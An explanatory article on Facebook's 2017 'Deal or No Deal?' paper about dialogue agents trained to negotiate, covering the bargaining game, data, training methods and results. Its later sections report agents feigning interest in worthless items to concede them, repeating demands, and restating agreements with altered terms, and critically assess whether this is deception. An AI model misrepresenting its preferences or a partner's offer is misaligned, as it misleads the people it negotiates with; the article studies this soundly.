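# "Deal or No Deal?": the 2017 Facebook paper on training dialogue agents to negotiate

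## The bargaining game and the human dialogues

*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) is a paper on computer programs that learn to negotiate in written English from examples of people negotiating. Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats, Yann Dauphin, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra wrote it at Facebook AI Research (FAIR). They posted it on the preprint server arXiv in June 2017 and published it that September at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in Copenhagen. Facebook announced the work and released the code on 14 June, in a blog post that AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) attributes to Lewis and Batra. Lewis, the first author, joined Facebook after a doctorate at Edinburgh and a postdoctoral position at the University of Washington, according to his company profile, Facebook's *Mike Lewis*.

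People outside the field mostly know "Deal or No Deal?" for reporting that its programs had learned to deceive, and for a misleading press story in the summer of 2017. The story claimed that the programs had invented their own language and that Facebook had then shut them down.

An agent here is a program that negotiates by exchanging messages and then entering a deal. Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network, the supervised model, on human dialogues to predict what the negotiators wrote. They then tried to improve on imitation in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning (RL), which makes choices more likely when they led to a high reward. The agent practised by self-play, negotiating with a copy of the model. The second was dialogue rollouts, which simulate the conversation to its end to estimate how many points a message will bring. Both methods require a game that ends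 in a score.

### Learning from raw dialogue

Earlier programs that negotiated in natural language translated each sentence into hand-designed symbols before deciding how to respond. *The Negochat Corpus of Human-agent Negotiation Dialogues*, by Konovalov, Artstein and colleagues, gives a typical example from bargaining over a job contract, in which "I offer you a salary of 20,000" becomes Offer(Salary=20,000). A strategy module then picks a reply in the same notation, and another component translates it into English.

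This arrangement keeps the bargaining logic simple, but it relies on translating sentences into symbols correctly. The agent in *NegoChat* (Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2014) recognised 58 such symbols, called dialogue acts. In tests with people, its language component got the full set of acts exactly right for 54% of sentences, and for 58% when attached to an older agent whose partners wrote less varied messages. NegoChat still got better deals than the older agent, and in less time, so a system could be useful even with a weak translator. The notation also had limits. Konovalov and colleagues, who had annotators label 105 dialogues by hand, point out that their symbols could not express a conditional offer, such as a company car in return for either longer hours or a smaller pension.

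Earlier work had also applied reinforcement learning to negotiation. In *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuayáhuitl and Keizer (2015) used it to train an agent to trade resources in the board game Settlers of Catan. The agent won 53% of games against three automated players, while a player trained on human dialogues won 27% against the same three. Lewis and colleagues class this system, too, with those that first map language to symbols.

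Their own agents had no such layer. A single network took in the words of the conversation and produced the next words, and it learned only from the text of human dialogues and the deals that people made. Researchers call this end-to-end training. It makes data easier to collect, since nobody has to annotate anything, and it lets a program handle sentences that no designer foresaw. The drawback is that no part of the program is guaranteed to keep track of the offers. The network has to learn from examples that "I'll take the rest" refers to whatever the previous offer left over. In the slides for their conference talk, *Deal of No Deal?* (the misprint is in the original), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues treat it as an open question whether end-to-end models can learn the reasoning that negotiation requires.

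### The rules

The game is a version of multi-issue bargaining, in which two parties must settle several matters in one agreement and each has private payoffs for the possible outcomes. Lewis and colleagues took their version from *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (2015) by DeVault, Mell and Gratch, who trace the format to work by Kelley and Schenitzki in 1972. In *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*, also from 2015, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues called it a de facto standard for teaching and research on negotiation, because a few numbers are enough to create very different situations. Economists have also studied related games. In *The importance of the agenda in bargaining* (1990), which the Facebook paper cites, Chaim Fershtman analyses players who settle the issues one at a time and finds that the outcome may be inefficient when they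 disagree about which issues matter most.

DeVault and colleagues had pairs of people sit at a table and divide the contents of a storage locker: a painting, two lamps and three records. Lewis and colleagues used books, hats and balls instead, and had people negotiate by typing rather than speaking. They also generated more than two thousand sets of payoffs, compared with two in the storage-locker study.

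A scenario is one set of items together with the private values that the two players put on them. Each scenario has between five and seven items of the three types, and every item must go to one player or the other. A player's value function lists the points that each item is worth to that player. The other player cannot see it and has to guess it from the conversation. The authors drew the values at random, under three constraints:

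- The whole collection is worth exactly 10 points to each player. With *n* items of a type and *v* points for each, *n*₁*v*₁ + *n*₂*v*₂ + *n*₃*v*₃ = 10.
- Every item is worth something to at least one player.
- Some items are worth something to both.

The players take turns writing whatever they like. When one of them signals that they have a deal, each separately enters the division they believe they agreed on. If the entries match, each player gets the points for the items they receive. If the entries conflict, both get zero, even if one player simply misread the conversation. After 10 turns, the players may also leave without a deal, in which case both get zero.

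Negotiation researchers use the term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" for what a party gets if talks fail, and in real bargaining it is a main source of power. In this game every player gets zero without a deal, so a player who cares only about points does better with any deal worth at least one point than by walking away. DeVault and colleagues, by contrast, paid their participants a small amount if time ran out.

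### One scenario in full

Lewis and colleagues print a conversation between a person and one of their agents over one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 points to the person, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. The full set was worth 10 points to each of them.

The book and the hat can each go to either the agent or the human, and the human can receive zero to three balls, so there are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible splits. The table shows the points for each split, with the agent's before the slash and the human's after it.

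| The agent takes | Human gets 3 balls | Human gets 2 balls | Human gets 1 ball | Human gets no balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book and hat | **10 / 6** | 10 / 4 | 10 / 2 | 10 / 0 |
| Book only | **6 / 7** | 6 / 5 | 6 / 3 | 6 / 1 |
| Hat only | **4 / 9** | 4 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 3 |
| Neither | **0 / 10** | 0 / 8 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 4 |

A deal is Pareto optimal if neither player can gain points without the other losing some. The four splits in bold are Pareto optimal. In the other twelve, the agent holds at least one ball, which is worth nothing to it but would give the human 2 points. Switching from one bold split to another always raises one player's score and lowers the other's.

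A split is Pareto optimal if neither side could score more without the other scoring less, however unfair the split is. The split that leaves the agent with no points is Pareto optimal, and so is 6/7, the most even of the four. The joint totals also differ, from 16 points at the top of the column to 10 at the bottom.

The two players cannot both score 10. The agent needs both the book and the hat to reach 10, but the human values all five items and so needs those two as well. This is true in every scenario, because a perfect score requires every item that a player values, and the rules ensure that the two players value at least one item in common.

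Only one side wants the balls, which makes them what Gratch and colleagues call a compatible issue, since the other side loses nothing by granting them. They warn that such an issue invites misrepresentation, because a party can pretend to value the item and then trade it for something it does want. In this scenario the agent could demand the balls, give them up with apparent reluctance, and ask for the book in return. The rules themselves make this possible, because an item type can be worth zero to one player and no one checks what players claim.

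### The human dialogues

The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to play the game. It accepted only workers in the United States with an approval rating of 95% and at least 5,000 completed tasks. Each dialogue paid $0.15, plus a $0.05 bonus for the maximum score of ten, so raising a score from five to eight earned a worker nothing extra. DeVault and colleagues had instead converted the value of each deal into tickets for a $100 lottery, so every improvement slightly raised a player's chance of winning. The bonus may have made some of the Facebook players more stubborn, but nobody compared the two schemes.

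The workers produced 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios, so two or three pairs typically played each scenario. The researchers set aside 252 scenarios as a test set and did not train the network on them, so it could not do well on the test by memorizing how players had divided the same items.

| Human dialogues | |
|---|---|
| Dialogues | 5,808 |
| Scenarios | 2,236 |
| Average turns per dialogue | 6.6 |
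| Average words per turn | 7.6 |
| Agreement rate | 80.1% |
| Average score (out of 10) | 6.0 |
| Pareto optimal deals | 76.9% |

The conversations are only about fifty words long, but they can get heated. In one example from Lewis and colleagues' slides, a player offers three books and claims everything else, then makes a "final offer" of four books. The partner calls the deal unfair and demands an even split or nothing. Each tells the other to enjoy walking away empty-handed. One of them then settles for a hat and a book, and the other says it was a pleasure doing business.

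The agreement rate, the share of dialogues in which both players enter the same deal, was 80.1% for the human conversations. In the rest, more than 1,100 dialogues, both players scored zero, although a deal worth something to each was nearly always available. The rate does not distinguish players who walked away from players who thought they had agreed but entered different splits.

Because failures are this common, an average score can mean two things. Score (all) counts every failed negotiation as zero, and score (agreed) is the average over completed deals only. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

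score (all) = agreement rate × score (agreed)

Suppose one negotiator averages 8 points per completed deal but closes only 60% of the time, and another averages 6 points and closes 90%. The first does better on score (agreed), by 8 to 6, but worse on score (all), by 4.8 to 5.4, so comparing agents requires both figures. The paper doesn't label its human average of 6.0 as either one. If that average includes failed negotiations, completed deals averaged about 7.5 points, and if it excludes them, the average over all dialogues was about 4.8.

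The Pareto figure covers completed deals. In nearly a quarter of them, at least one player could have scored more without lowering the other's score, as one would expect when neither can see the other's values. The figure is an imperfect measure of skill because it depends on the scenarios. If both players assign the same values to the items, one can gain points only if the other loses them, so every possible split is Pareto optimal, even if the players negotiate carelessly.

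### What the game can measure

The points in this game measure how good a deal an agent got, so no judge has to read the messages, whereas most conversation is hard to grade because a remark can have many good replies. A program can play thousands of games against another program and get a usable score from each, which makes reinforcement learning practical here. The points also put an agent and its human partner on the same scale. Lewis and colleagues chose negotiation partly because of this scoring and partly because it lies between full cooperation and pure conflict. The players need each other to score any points, but each has reason to hide information.

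The score does not capture most of what people do when they bargain outside a laboratory. The values are fixed before the first message, so no argument can make a hat worth more to anyone. Players have no quality to dispute and cannot add anything to the deal from outside the pool. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, observe that in such games "most utterances are direct offers", whereas real negotiation involves more information gathering and persuasion.

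To get richer talk, they had workers haggle over the price of real items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. The workers praised the goods, offered free delivery, threw in extra films with a DVD player and mentioned a sick mother to win sympathy. The 6,682 conversations averaged 9.2 turns of 15.5 words and had a vocabulary of 13,928 words, compared with 2,719 for the Facebook dialogues by the same count. A 2017 network could imitate such a small range of language well, so fluent messages about books, hats and balls are weak evidence that a program could handle a wider conversation.

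## How the agents learned and planned

Lewis and colleagues compared four agents that use the same network design and first learned from human dialogues. The agents differ in whether they then trained through self-play and in how they pick each message. The names in capitals are the paper's.

| | Sends a message that a person would probably write | Sends the message that scores best in simulation |
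|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues only | LIKELIHOOD | ROLLOUTS |
| Human dialogues, then self-play | RL | RL+ROLLOUTS |

### Imitating people

The researchers turned each human dialogue into two training examples, one from each player's side. In the paper's example, two players divide three books, two hats and a ball. Player 1 asks for the books and hats and offers the ball, Player 2 demands one of the books as well, and Player 1 agrees.

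Player 1's training example begins with that player's values: 1 point for a book, 3 for a hat and 1 for the ball. Next comes the conversation, with markers labeling Player 1's messages as written and Player 2's as read. The example ends with what Player 1 received, two books and two hats. Player 2's example has that player's values (2, 1 and 2), the same conversation with the markers swapped, and the items Player 2 received, one book and the ball. Neither example includes the partner's values, so the network gets only the information a player would have. Because each dialogue produces two examples, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 1,052 test examples for the 526 dialogues that the researchers held out.

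The model is built from recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running list of numbers, its hidden state, as a memory of what came before. Lewis and colleagues used four of them, of a type called the gated recurrent unit:

- One network encodes the player's goals. It reads six numbers, the count and the value of each item type, and condenses them into a single vector.
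- Another predicts the conversation word by word. At each step it receives the previous word and the goal vector, which helps it learn how words relate to values.
- The remaining two read the finished dialogue, one forwards and one backwards, to predict the deal. An attention mechanism gives some parts of the dialogue more weight than others, so that "you can have one hat" can count for more than "thanks".

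Training adjusts all of these together to minimise one quantity, the loss:

loss = −Σ log *p*(word | earlier words, goals) − 0.5 × Σ log *p*(deal entry | whole dialogue, goals)

The first sum measures how badly the model predicted the words. A word that the model gave a 50% probability adds 0.7 to the loss, and a word it gave 1% adds 4.6. The second sum does the same for the numbers in the final deal, at half the weight. The researchers excluded a dialogue from the second sum if the two people had entered different deals.

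In a conversation, the model draws each word at random according to its predicted probabilities until it produces a marker that ends its turn. It then reads the partner's reply and continues. The researchers made the draws less random by doubling the model's raw word scores, so a word that had been twice as probable as another became four times as probable.

Once either player ends the dialogue, the model has to enter a deal, which consists of six numbers giving how many books, hats and balls each player gets. A separate classifier predicts each number, so the six best guesses might together give the same hat to both players. To prevent this, the program lists every valid division, of which there are 24 for three books, two hats and a ball. It multiplies the six probabilities for each division and enters the division with the highest product.

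The model learns to predict the partner's words as well as the player's own. It can therefore continue a conversation without a partner, writing each side's messages in turn until the dialogue ends and then predicting the deal. The rollouts depend on this ability, though an agent would not need it just to reply.

### Why the imitator gives in

The supervised model wrote fluent messages but bargained badly. In an example from the slides by Lewis and colleagues, the model responds to the offer "I'll take everything" with "Sounds good to me!" Lewis presented the work at Stanford on 17 August 2017, according to Stanford NLP's *NLP Seminar Schedule* (2026).

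The loss does not include points. The model receives the player's values as input, but training uses them only where they help predict what a person wrote. Acceptances are also easier to predict than counter-offers, because there are few ways to write "ok, deal" and many ways to propose another split. Any particular counter-offer therefore has a low probability, even when people often make counter-offers.

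The less random word choice probably made this worse. Suppose people accept an offer half the time, always starting with "ok", and otherwise start a counter-offer with one of five other equally common words. A model that reproduced these frequencies would also accept half the time. Doubling the scores would raise that to about 83%.

Yarats and Lewis (2017) later measured how often a similar imitation model sent generic messages such as "deal" or "ok". In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, they ran 1,000 dialogues between this conventional model and a new one that chooses the gist of a message before its wording. The conventional model sent generic messages 815 times, and the new one 245 times.

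### Practising against a fixed copy

Self-play starts with two copies of the supervised model, one of which learns while the other stays fixed. They negotiate under the same rules as the human players, and the learning agent's reward is the points it scores.

Lewis and colleagues updated the agent with REINFORCE, a standard method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes the agent's words more probable after a better-than-average result and less probable after a worse one. The size of the change depends on a weight for each word that the agent wrote:

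weight = 0.95^(*T* − *t*) × (*r* − *μ*)

Here *r* is the agent's points in this negotiation, *μ* is the running average of its points so far, *T* is the length of the dialogue and *t* is the position of the word. The update takes the shift in the network's parameters that would raise the word's log-probability and multiplies it by this weight.

If the average result is 5.5 points, a deal worth 8 is 2.5 points above average. A word at the very end of the negotiation gets the full weight of 2.5, and a word 20 steps earlier gets 0.95²⁰ × 2.5, or about 0.9. The discount factor of 0.95 concentrates the change on the closing words. If the agents had failed to agree, the result would have been 5.5 points below average, and the earlier word's weight would have been about −2.

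Scores in a negotiation are never negative, so an update based on raw points would make the agent's words more probable after every deal, good or bad. Learning would then depend on small differences between these increases. Subtracting the agent's average score from each result makes the updates less noisy. It also makes words less probable when they lead to a below-average deal, such as one worth 5 points when the agent usually gets 5.5.

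The method cannot identify which words earned the points. As Facebook describes it, the reward passes back through every word the agent produced, so a successful negotiation reinforces a clumsy phrase along with the demand that won the hats. These accidents tend to cancel out over many conversations, but they can do damage in the meantime. Yarats and Lewis also point out that the same parameters determine what the agent proposes and how it words the proposal, so an update that improves its bargaining can make its English worse.

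During reinforcement learning, the researchers updated only one of the two copies of the model, because the messages diverged from human language when both learned. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one supervised update on 16 examples from the human dialogues.

The agents practiced on 4,086 simulated conversations, a small number for reinforcement learning and fewer than the 5,808 that people had produced. With one reinforcement update per conversation, the agents also received roughly a thousand supervised updates during this practice. In the Stanford slides, Lewis and colleagues list sensitivity to the training settings among the method's drawbacks.

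### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Rollouts leave the network as it is and change how the agent chooses a message. Whenever it is the agent's turn, the program goes through these steps:

1. It samples 10 candidate messages from the model.
2. For each candidate, it lets the model write the rest of the conversation, both sides included, and does this 5 times.
3. For each of the 5 endings, it finds the most probable deal, counts the points the agent would get, and multiplies them by the probability of that deal.
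4. It averages the 5 results and sends the candidate with the highest average.

The slides from Lewis and colleagues show a small example with two candidate replies and two simulated endings for each. The partner has offered the agent one book and claimed everything else. The agent could accept ("Great deal, thanks!") or refuse ("No way, I need all 3 hats"). In one ending after a refusal, the partner gives in and the agent scores 9. In the other, the partner offers two hats and the agent scores 6. Refusing therefore averages 7.5 points, while accepting earns 2 in both endings, so the agent refuses. The supervised model alone might well have accepted, since it chooses replies by how likely they are, and acceptances are likely.

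The example leaves out the multiplication in step 3, which the full method needs because conflicting entries score zero. Suppose one message leads to a deal worth 10 points, but the simulated conversation is so ambiguous that the model gives that deal a probability of only 50%, so the message counts as 5. Another message leads to a clear deal worth 7 points with a probability of 90%. It counts as 6.3, so the agent prefers it. The probability is based on the agent's own reading of the dialogue, so it only roughly approximates the chance that the partner will enter the same deal.

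Planning requires extra computation while the agent is negotiating. Ten candidate messages with five possible endings each make 50 simulated conversations for every message sent. But the designers can add planning to a finished model without further training. They can also change the goal. If the items had different values, the same procedure would immediately rank the messages differently.

Rollouts can also select messages that people seldom write. Lewis and colleagues give the example of deceptive messages, to which the model assigns a low probability because people were generally honest in the training dialogues. The agent can still choose such a message if its simulated endings score well, but only if it is among the 10 candidates sampled. A message with a 2% chance on each draw appears in only about 18% of sets of ten.

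The candidates may also be too much alike. Yarats and Lewis note that ten different strings can all paraphrase one proposal, so it hardly matters which one the agent sends. Their new design represents the gist of a message with one of 50 codes, which it learns from how conversations continue after the message. The program picks several different codes and writes one candidate for each. Against an opponent without rollouts, this method scored 8.41 on average, compared with 7.81 for ordinary rollouts. The original agents' planning was therefore limited partly by the messages they had to choose from.

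The combination of imitation, reinforcement learning and simulated play follows AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A Go program can compute the exact board position after any move and search a branching tree of moves and replies. The negotiation agents look for the best option only for their next message, and the model samples the rest of the dialogue. Lewis and colleagues suggest tree search as an extension, but a negotiator has far more possible messages at each turn than a Go player has moves.

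Later researchers have applied the same idea in training. *CollabLLM*, a 2025 paper on making chatbots better collaborators, describes a reward based on simulated future conversations. The model learns to prefer replies that lead to good conversations, so it doesn't run the simulations each time it answers.

### The simulated partner

Self-play and rollouts both use a model that imitates people to estimate how a person would respond. In self-play, that model is the fixed copy, which has its own values and negotiates for itself. In a rollout, the agent's network writes the partner's lines. It is given the agent's values but none for the partner, so it can infer the partner's values only from the conversation so far.

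The supervised model's tendency to agree therefore affects both methods. An agent that practises against a partner who accepts poor offers learns that stubborn demands work, and one that simulates such a partner when planning will predict that refusing an offer brings a better one. Lewis and colleagues report that real people often preferred no deal to giving in to an uncompromising opponent, and that the simulated partner did not capture this well.

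In the Stanford example, the better choice depends on how often partners leave when the agent refuses. Accepting is worth 2 points, and refusing is worth 7.5 if the partner always stays to bargain. Refusing remains the better choice until about 73% of partners leave. If 80% leave, refusing is worth only 1.5 points on average, but an agent whose simulated partner never leaves will still value it at 7.5. As the paper describes the procedure, each simulated dialogue ends in a complete division of the items, so a partner's departure is not a separate outcome and can be reflected only in a lower probability of a deal.

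Current work still relies on fixed simulated partners. In *MIMESIS* (2026), researchers train a model to simulate users, freeze it, and then improve an agent by reinforcement learning in conversation with it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users, though built on much stronger language models than those of 2017, were too cooperative and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which inflated the agent's success rate. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Although customer service differs from bargaining, the 2017 agents also trained against a partner that was too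 easy to deal with.

One remedy is to model the particular opponent instead of people in general. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method similar to dialogue rollouts for negotiations that the same two parties repeat many times. A language model proposes several strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation for each, and picks the best, again without retraining. A second language model plays the opponent after reading the record of earlier rounds. They also prove that, in the two games they study, no single strategy is best against every opponent, which is a reason to keep adapting. When the record doesn't show clearly how the opponent would react, they instruct the simulator to lean towards outcomes that favour the agent, to encourage exploration. A wrong guess then affects only one round and provides information for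 the next. The Facebook agents negotiated with each human partner only once, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds or correct a mistake in later ones.

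## What the tests against models and people showed

Lewis and colleagues tested all four agents on scenarios held out of training. Each agent negotiated with LIKELIHOOD, the supervised model, in one test and with Mechanical Turk workers in the other. The researchers told the workers that their partner was another person, and few appeared to notice that it was a model.

In the table, the agent's score comes before the slash and its opponent's after it.

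| Agent | Opponent | Score (all) | Score (agreed) | Agreement rate | Pareto optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIKELIHOOD | Model | 5.4 / 5.5 | 6.2 / 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| RL | Model | 7.1 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| ROLLOUTS | Model | 7.3 / 5.1 | 7.9 / 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| RL+ROLLOUTS | Model | 8.3 / 4.2 | 8.8 / 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |
| LIKELIHOOD | People | 4.7 / 5.8 | 6.2 / 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
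| RL | People | 4.3 / 5.0 | 6.4 / 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| ROLLOUTS | People | 5.2 / 5.4 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| RL+ROLLOUTS | People | 4.6 / 4.2 | 8.0 / 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

### Against the supervised model

LIKELIHOOD playing against itself gives a baseline. The two sides scored about the same, as expected, and in half of their deals one side could have scored more without the other scoring less. The other three agents all clearly outscored LIKELIHOOD. RL+ROLLOUTS beat it 8.3 to 4.2 and also closed the most deals, so bargaining harder did not lead to fewer deals against an opponent that gives in easily.

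However, the agents had practised against this opponent or used it to predict their partner's replies. A high score here shows that the methods work when the partner behaves as expected.

Lewis and colleagues also compare these results with the human dialogues and conclude that their best models reached agreement more often than people, with better scores and similar Pareto efficiency. But the people in those dialogues were bargaining with each other, so a fairer comparison is with the workers who negotiated against LIKELIHOOD. Those workers averaged 5.8 points and reached a deal 76.5% of the time, so RL+ROLLOUTS did score higher against LIKELIHOOD than people did.

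### Against people

RL+ROLLOUTS was the only agent to outscore its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2. It nevertheless averaged slightly less than the imitator, because 43% of its negotiations failed:

- RL+ROLLOUTS: 0.572 × 8.0 = 4.6
- LIKELIHOOD: 0.765 × 6.2 = 4.7

Of the agents, ROLLOUTS earned the most against people, with 5.2 points. The human partners' average fell from 5.8 points with LIKELIHOOD to 4.2 with RL+ROLLOUTS. The two sides' combined average also fell, from 10.5 points per negotiation to 8.8, even though the deals that RL+ROLLOUTS closed were worth more in total (15.1 points, compared with 13.8 for LIKELIHOOD).

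Because the four agents combine two methods, one can subtract scores to see what each method contributed.

| Change in the agent's score (all) | Against the model | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Adding self-play to LIKELIHOOD | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| Adding self-play to ROLLOUTS | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adding rollouts to LIKELIHOOD | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| Adding rollouts to RL | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Rollouts helped against both the model and people, though much less against people. Self-play helped only against the model. This may be because rollouts start afresh from whatever the partner has just written, while self-play builds in habits that worked on the practice partner.

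These differences are small, and the paper reports neither the number of conversations with people nor margins of error. Failed deals alone make scores vary a lot between conversations. If each agent had negotiated with 200 people, the difference between RL+ROLLOUTS and LIKELIHOOD would have a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of at least 0.3 points. Their 0.1-point gap could then easily be due to chance, and the 0.5-point lead of ROLLOUTS over LIKELIHOOD would be weak evidence. The drop in agreement from 76.5% to 57.2% would be about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

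The share of Pareto optimal deals rises steadily from 66.2% to 82.4%, and the highest figure exceeds the 76.9% that people achieved with each other. The agents' aggressive demands may partly explain this. An agent that takes every item it values and leaves the rest always reaches a Pareto optimal deal, because its partner can gain only at its expense.

### Did reinforcement learning beat imitation?

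"Deal or No Deal?" states in its introduction that, for the first time, end-to-end dialogue agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans. This is true on score (agreed), where RL scored 6.4 to LIKELIHOOD's 6.2, and RL+ROLLOUTS scored 8.0 to ROLLOUTS' 7.1. It is false on score (all), where RL scored 4.3 to LIKELIHOOD's 4.7, and RL+ROLLOUTS scored 4.6 to ROLLOUTS' 5.2.

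Score (all) is the better test of the claim because self-play was meant to raise it. Another reason to prefer it is that Score (agreed) compares agents on different sets of partners. An agent that insists on ten points closes deals mostly with people willing to give in, and its average leaves out those who refuse.

In the slides for their talk, Lewis and colleagues plot a third measure, the agent's score minus its partner's. It rises from −1.1 for LIKELIHOOD through −0.7 and −0.2 to +0.4 for RL+ROLLOUTS. An agent that refused every deal would score zero, which would rank it above three of the four.

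Facebook went further in its announcement, saying that the performance of its best agent, which used both methods, "matched that of human negotiators." The agent did match the people it played against, but people playing each other agreed 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. If that average includes failed negotiations, the agent fell 1.4 points short. If it covers only completed deals, people averaged about 4.8 points across all negotiations, and the agent came close despite reaching far fewer deals.

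The same post contrasts people, who sometimes walk away, with a model that "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome". But more than four in ten of the model's negotiations with people ended without one. The paper reports these failures and attributes them largely to the agents' aggressive tactics.

### How the agents bargained

Conversations between people and RL+ROLLOUTS lasted 7.2 turns on average, compared with 5.3 for LIKELIHOOD. The agent's persistence sometimes benefited both sides. In the scenario with one book, one hat and three balls, the agent offered the balls in return for the book and hat. The human refused and proposed to keep only the book, a split worth 4 points to the agent and 3 to the human. The agent replied "Ok" and then repeated its original demand. This time the human accepted, which gave the agent 10 points and the human 6, better for both than the human's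 proposal.

More often, according to the paper, the goal-based agents rephrased the same demand each turn. In one conversation from the slides, an agent says four times that it will take the balls and the hat. Its partner offers the hat and book, asks for two balls, asks whether the agent is reading the messages, and then leaves. Yarats and Lewis later found that an agent trained with the 2017 method repeated a message word for word in 12% of dialogues, and they call this repetition an extortion tactic.

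Hard bargaining works on a partner that eventually gives in. The people who walked away instead had little money at stake. If they were paid the same as for the original dialogues, they gave up at most a five-cent bonus by leaving.

The agents also tended to open messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this from the human dialogues, where messages that begin this way usually come at the end and the other player seldom goes on bargaining. A model trained on those dialogues would therefore predict less resistance to an offer that starts with "I agree".

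The 2018 paper by Yarats and Lewis describes a more serious version, in which the agent appears to restate an agreement but changes its terms. One player says "you get 2 hats", and the agent answers, "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". They found this behaviour only in models that used rollouts, but give no count. It worked against other models. If a human missed the switch, the two players would enter different deals and both get zero. Some of the failures with people may therefore have been misunderstandings rather than walkouts.

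In self-play, 76% of LIKELIHOOD's messages were copies of sentences from the training data. The researchers read the rest and judged the overwhelming majority to be fluent English, at least in isolation.

Lewis and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's language resembled that of people. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, was 5.47 for LIKELIHOOD and 5.86 for RL. They also had each agent rank 2,083 human messages at points in real dialogues, and recorded the rank of the message the person had actually sent. Its average rank was 522 for LIKELIHOOD, 518 for RL, 844 for ROLLOUTS and 860 for RL+ROLLOUTS. A random ordering would average about 1,042. Rollouts moved the agents' choices furthest from what people would write, yet ROLLOUTS earned the most points with people. The researchers note that a departure from human messages can reflect a different strategy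 rather than worse language.

### "Learnt to deceive"

The paper's best-known claim is that the agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". As evidence, the researchers cite "numerous cases" of an agent showing interest in an item worthless to it and later conceding it as if in compromise. They print one example, with four books, two hats and a ball. The agent, RL+ROLLOUTS, valued only the hats, at 5 points each. The human valued the books at 1 point each, and the hats and ball at 2 each.

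The agent began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. The human refused, saying that the ball was "not going to give me anything". The agent then asked for just the hats and offered the rest, and the human accepted. The agent scored 10 and the human 6. The opening offer would have given them 10 and 2, so the agent lost no points by conceding the four books. The human's claim about the ball was the only false statement in the conversation, since the ball was worth 2 points to the human.

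Rollouts can favour a demand like this if it scores well in simulation. Suppose simulated conversations average 8 points after a demand for the hats and books, but only 7 after a demand for the hats alone, because the partner then tends to ask for a hat back. The agent would choose the larger demand. Self-play also reinforces a request for the books whenever it comes before a ten-point deal, and neither calculation includes a term for what the partner believes.

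The argument for calling this deception is that people infer what others value from what they demand. Facebook gives an example of how one player might reason about another, "you say you want the ball, so you must value it highly". A partner who reasons this way will think the agent wants the books and see it as a sacrifice when the agent gives them up. Negotiation researchers had already studied such tactics. Nazari and Gratch, in *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, describe a "misrepresentation game" in which a deceptive negotiator gains a disproportionate share while seeming honest and fair.

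On the other hand, asking for more than you expect to get is an ordinary way to open a negotiation, and the agent never said that the books were worth anything to it. It also may not have planned the concession. Both of its offers would have earned it 10 points, so the rollouts could distinguish them only by how readily the simulated partner accepted each one. If that partner accepts almost anything, the choice between them is random. After the human refused, the program planned again and made an offer that was easier to accept. But a simulated conversation could also have contained the whole sequence of demand, refusal and concession, so the printed dialogue doesn't show whether the agent planned it.

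Philosophers commonly require more than a misleading effect to call something deception. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A person can do this without saying anything false, by making a true remark or by packing a bag as though for a holiday. The agent's literal honesty therefore doesn't rule out deception, but the definition does require that the agent intend to deceive and that its partner end up with a false belief.

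The 2017 paper says that deceit requires "hypothesising the other agent's beliefs", but Lewis and colleagues did not examine whether their network represented those beliefs. Their slides are slightly more guarded than the paper, calling the models "apparently deliberately deceptive". In Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate*, Alex Rudnicky of Carnegie Mellon University said that such a system could work through complex human behaviour without truly understanding it.

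Later writers on AI deception have mostly avoided the question of intention. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and say that this doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals. They list the Facebook agents as an example and call the feigned interest a "deceptive plan". Their only source for the case is the 2017 paper, which doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or what any partner believed, so the example doesn't clearly meet even their own definition.

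A later survey with the same main title, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), proposes three observable signs that separate deception from an error that happens to benefit the sender. The signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the sender grows, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. Researchers could have checked the feigned interest for the first sign by counting how often LIKELIHOOD and RL+ROLLOUTS asked for worthless items, but the 2017 paper has no such count. The altered restatements are a stronger candidate for deception, because they misstate what the partner offered and appeared only in agents that chose messages by expected reward.

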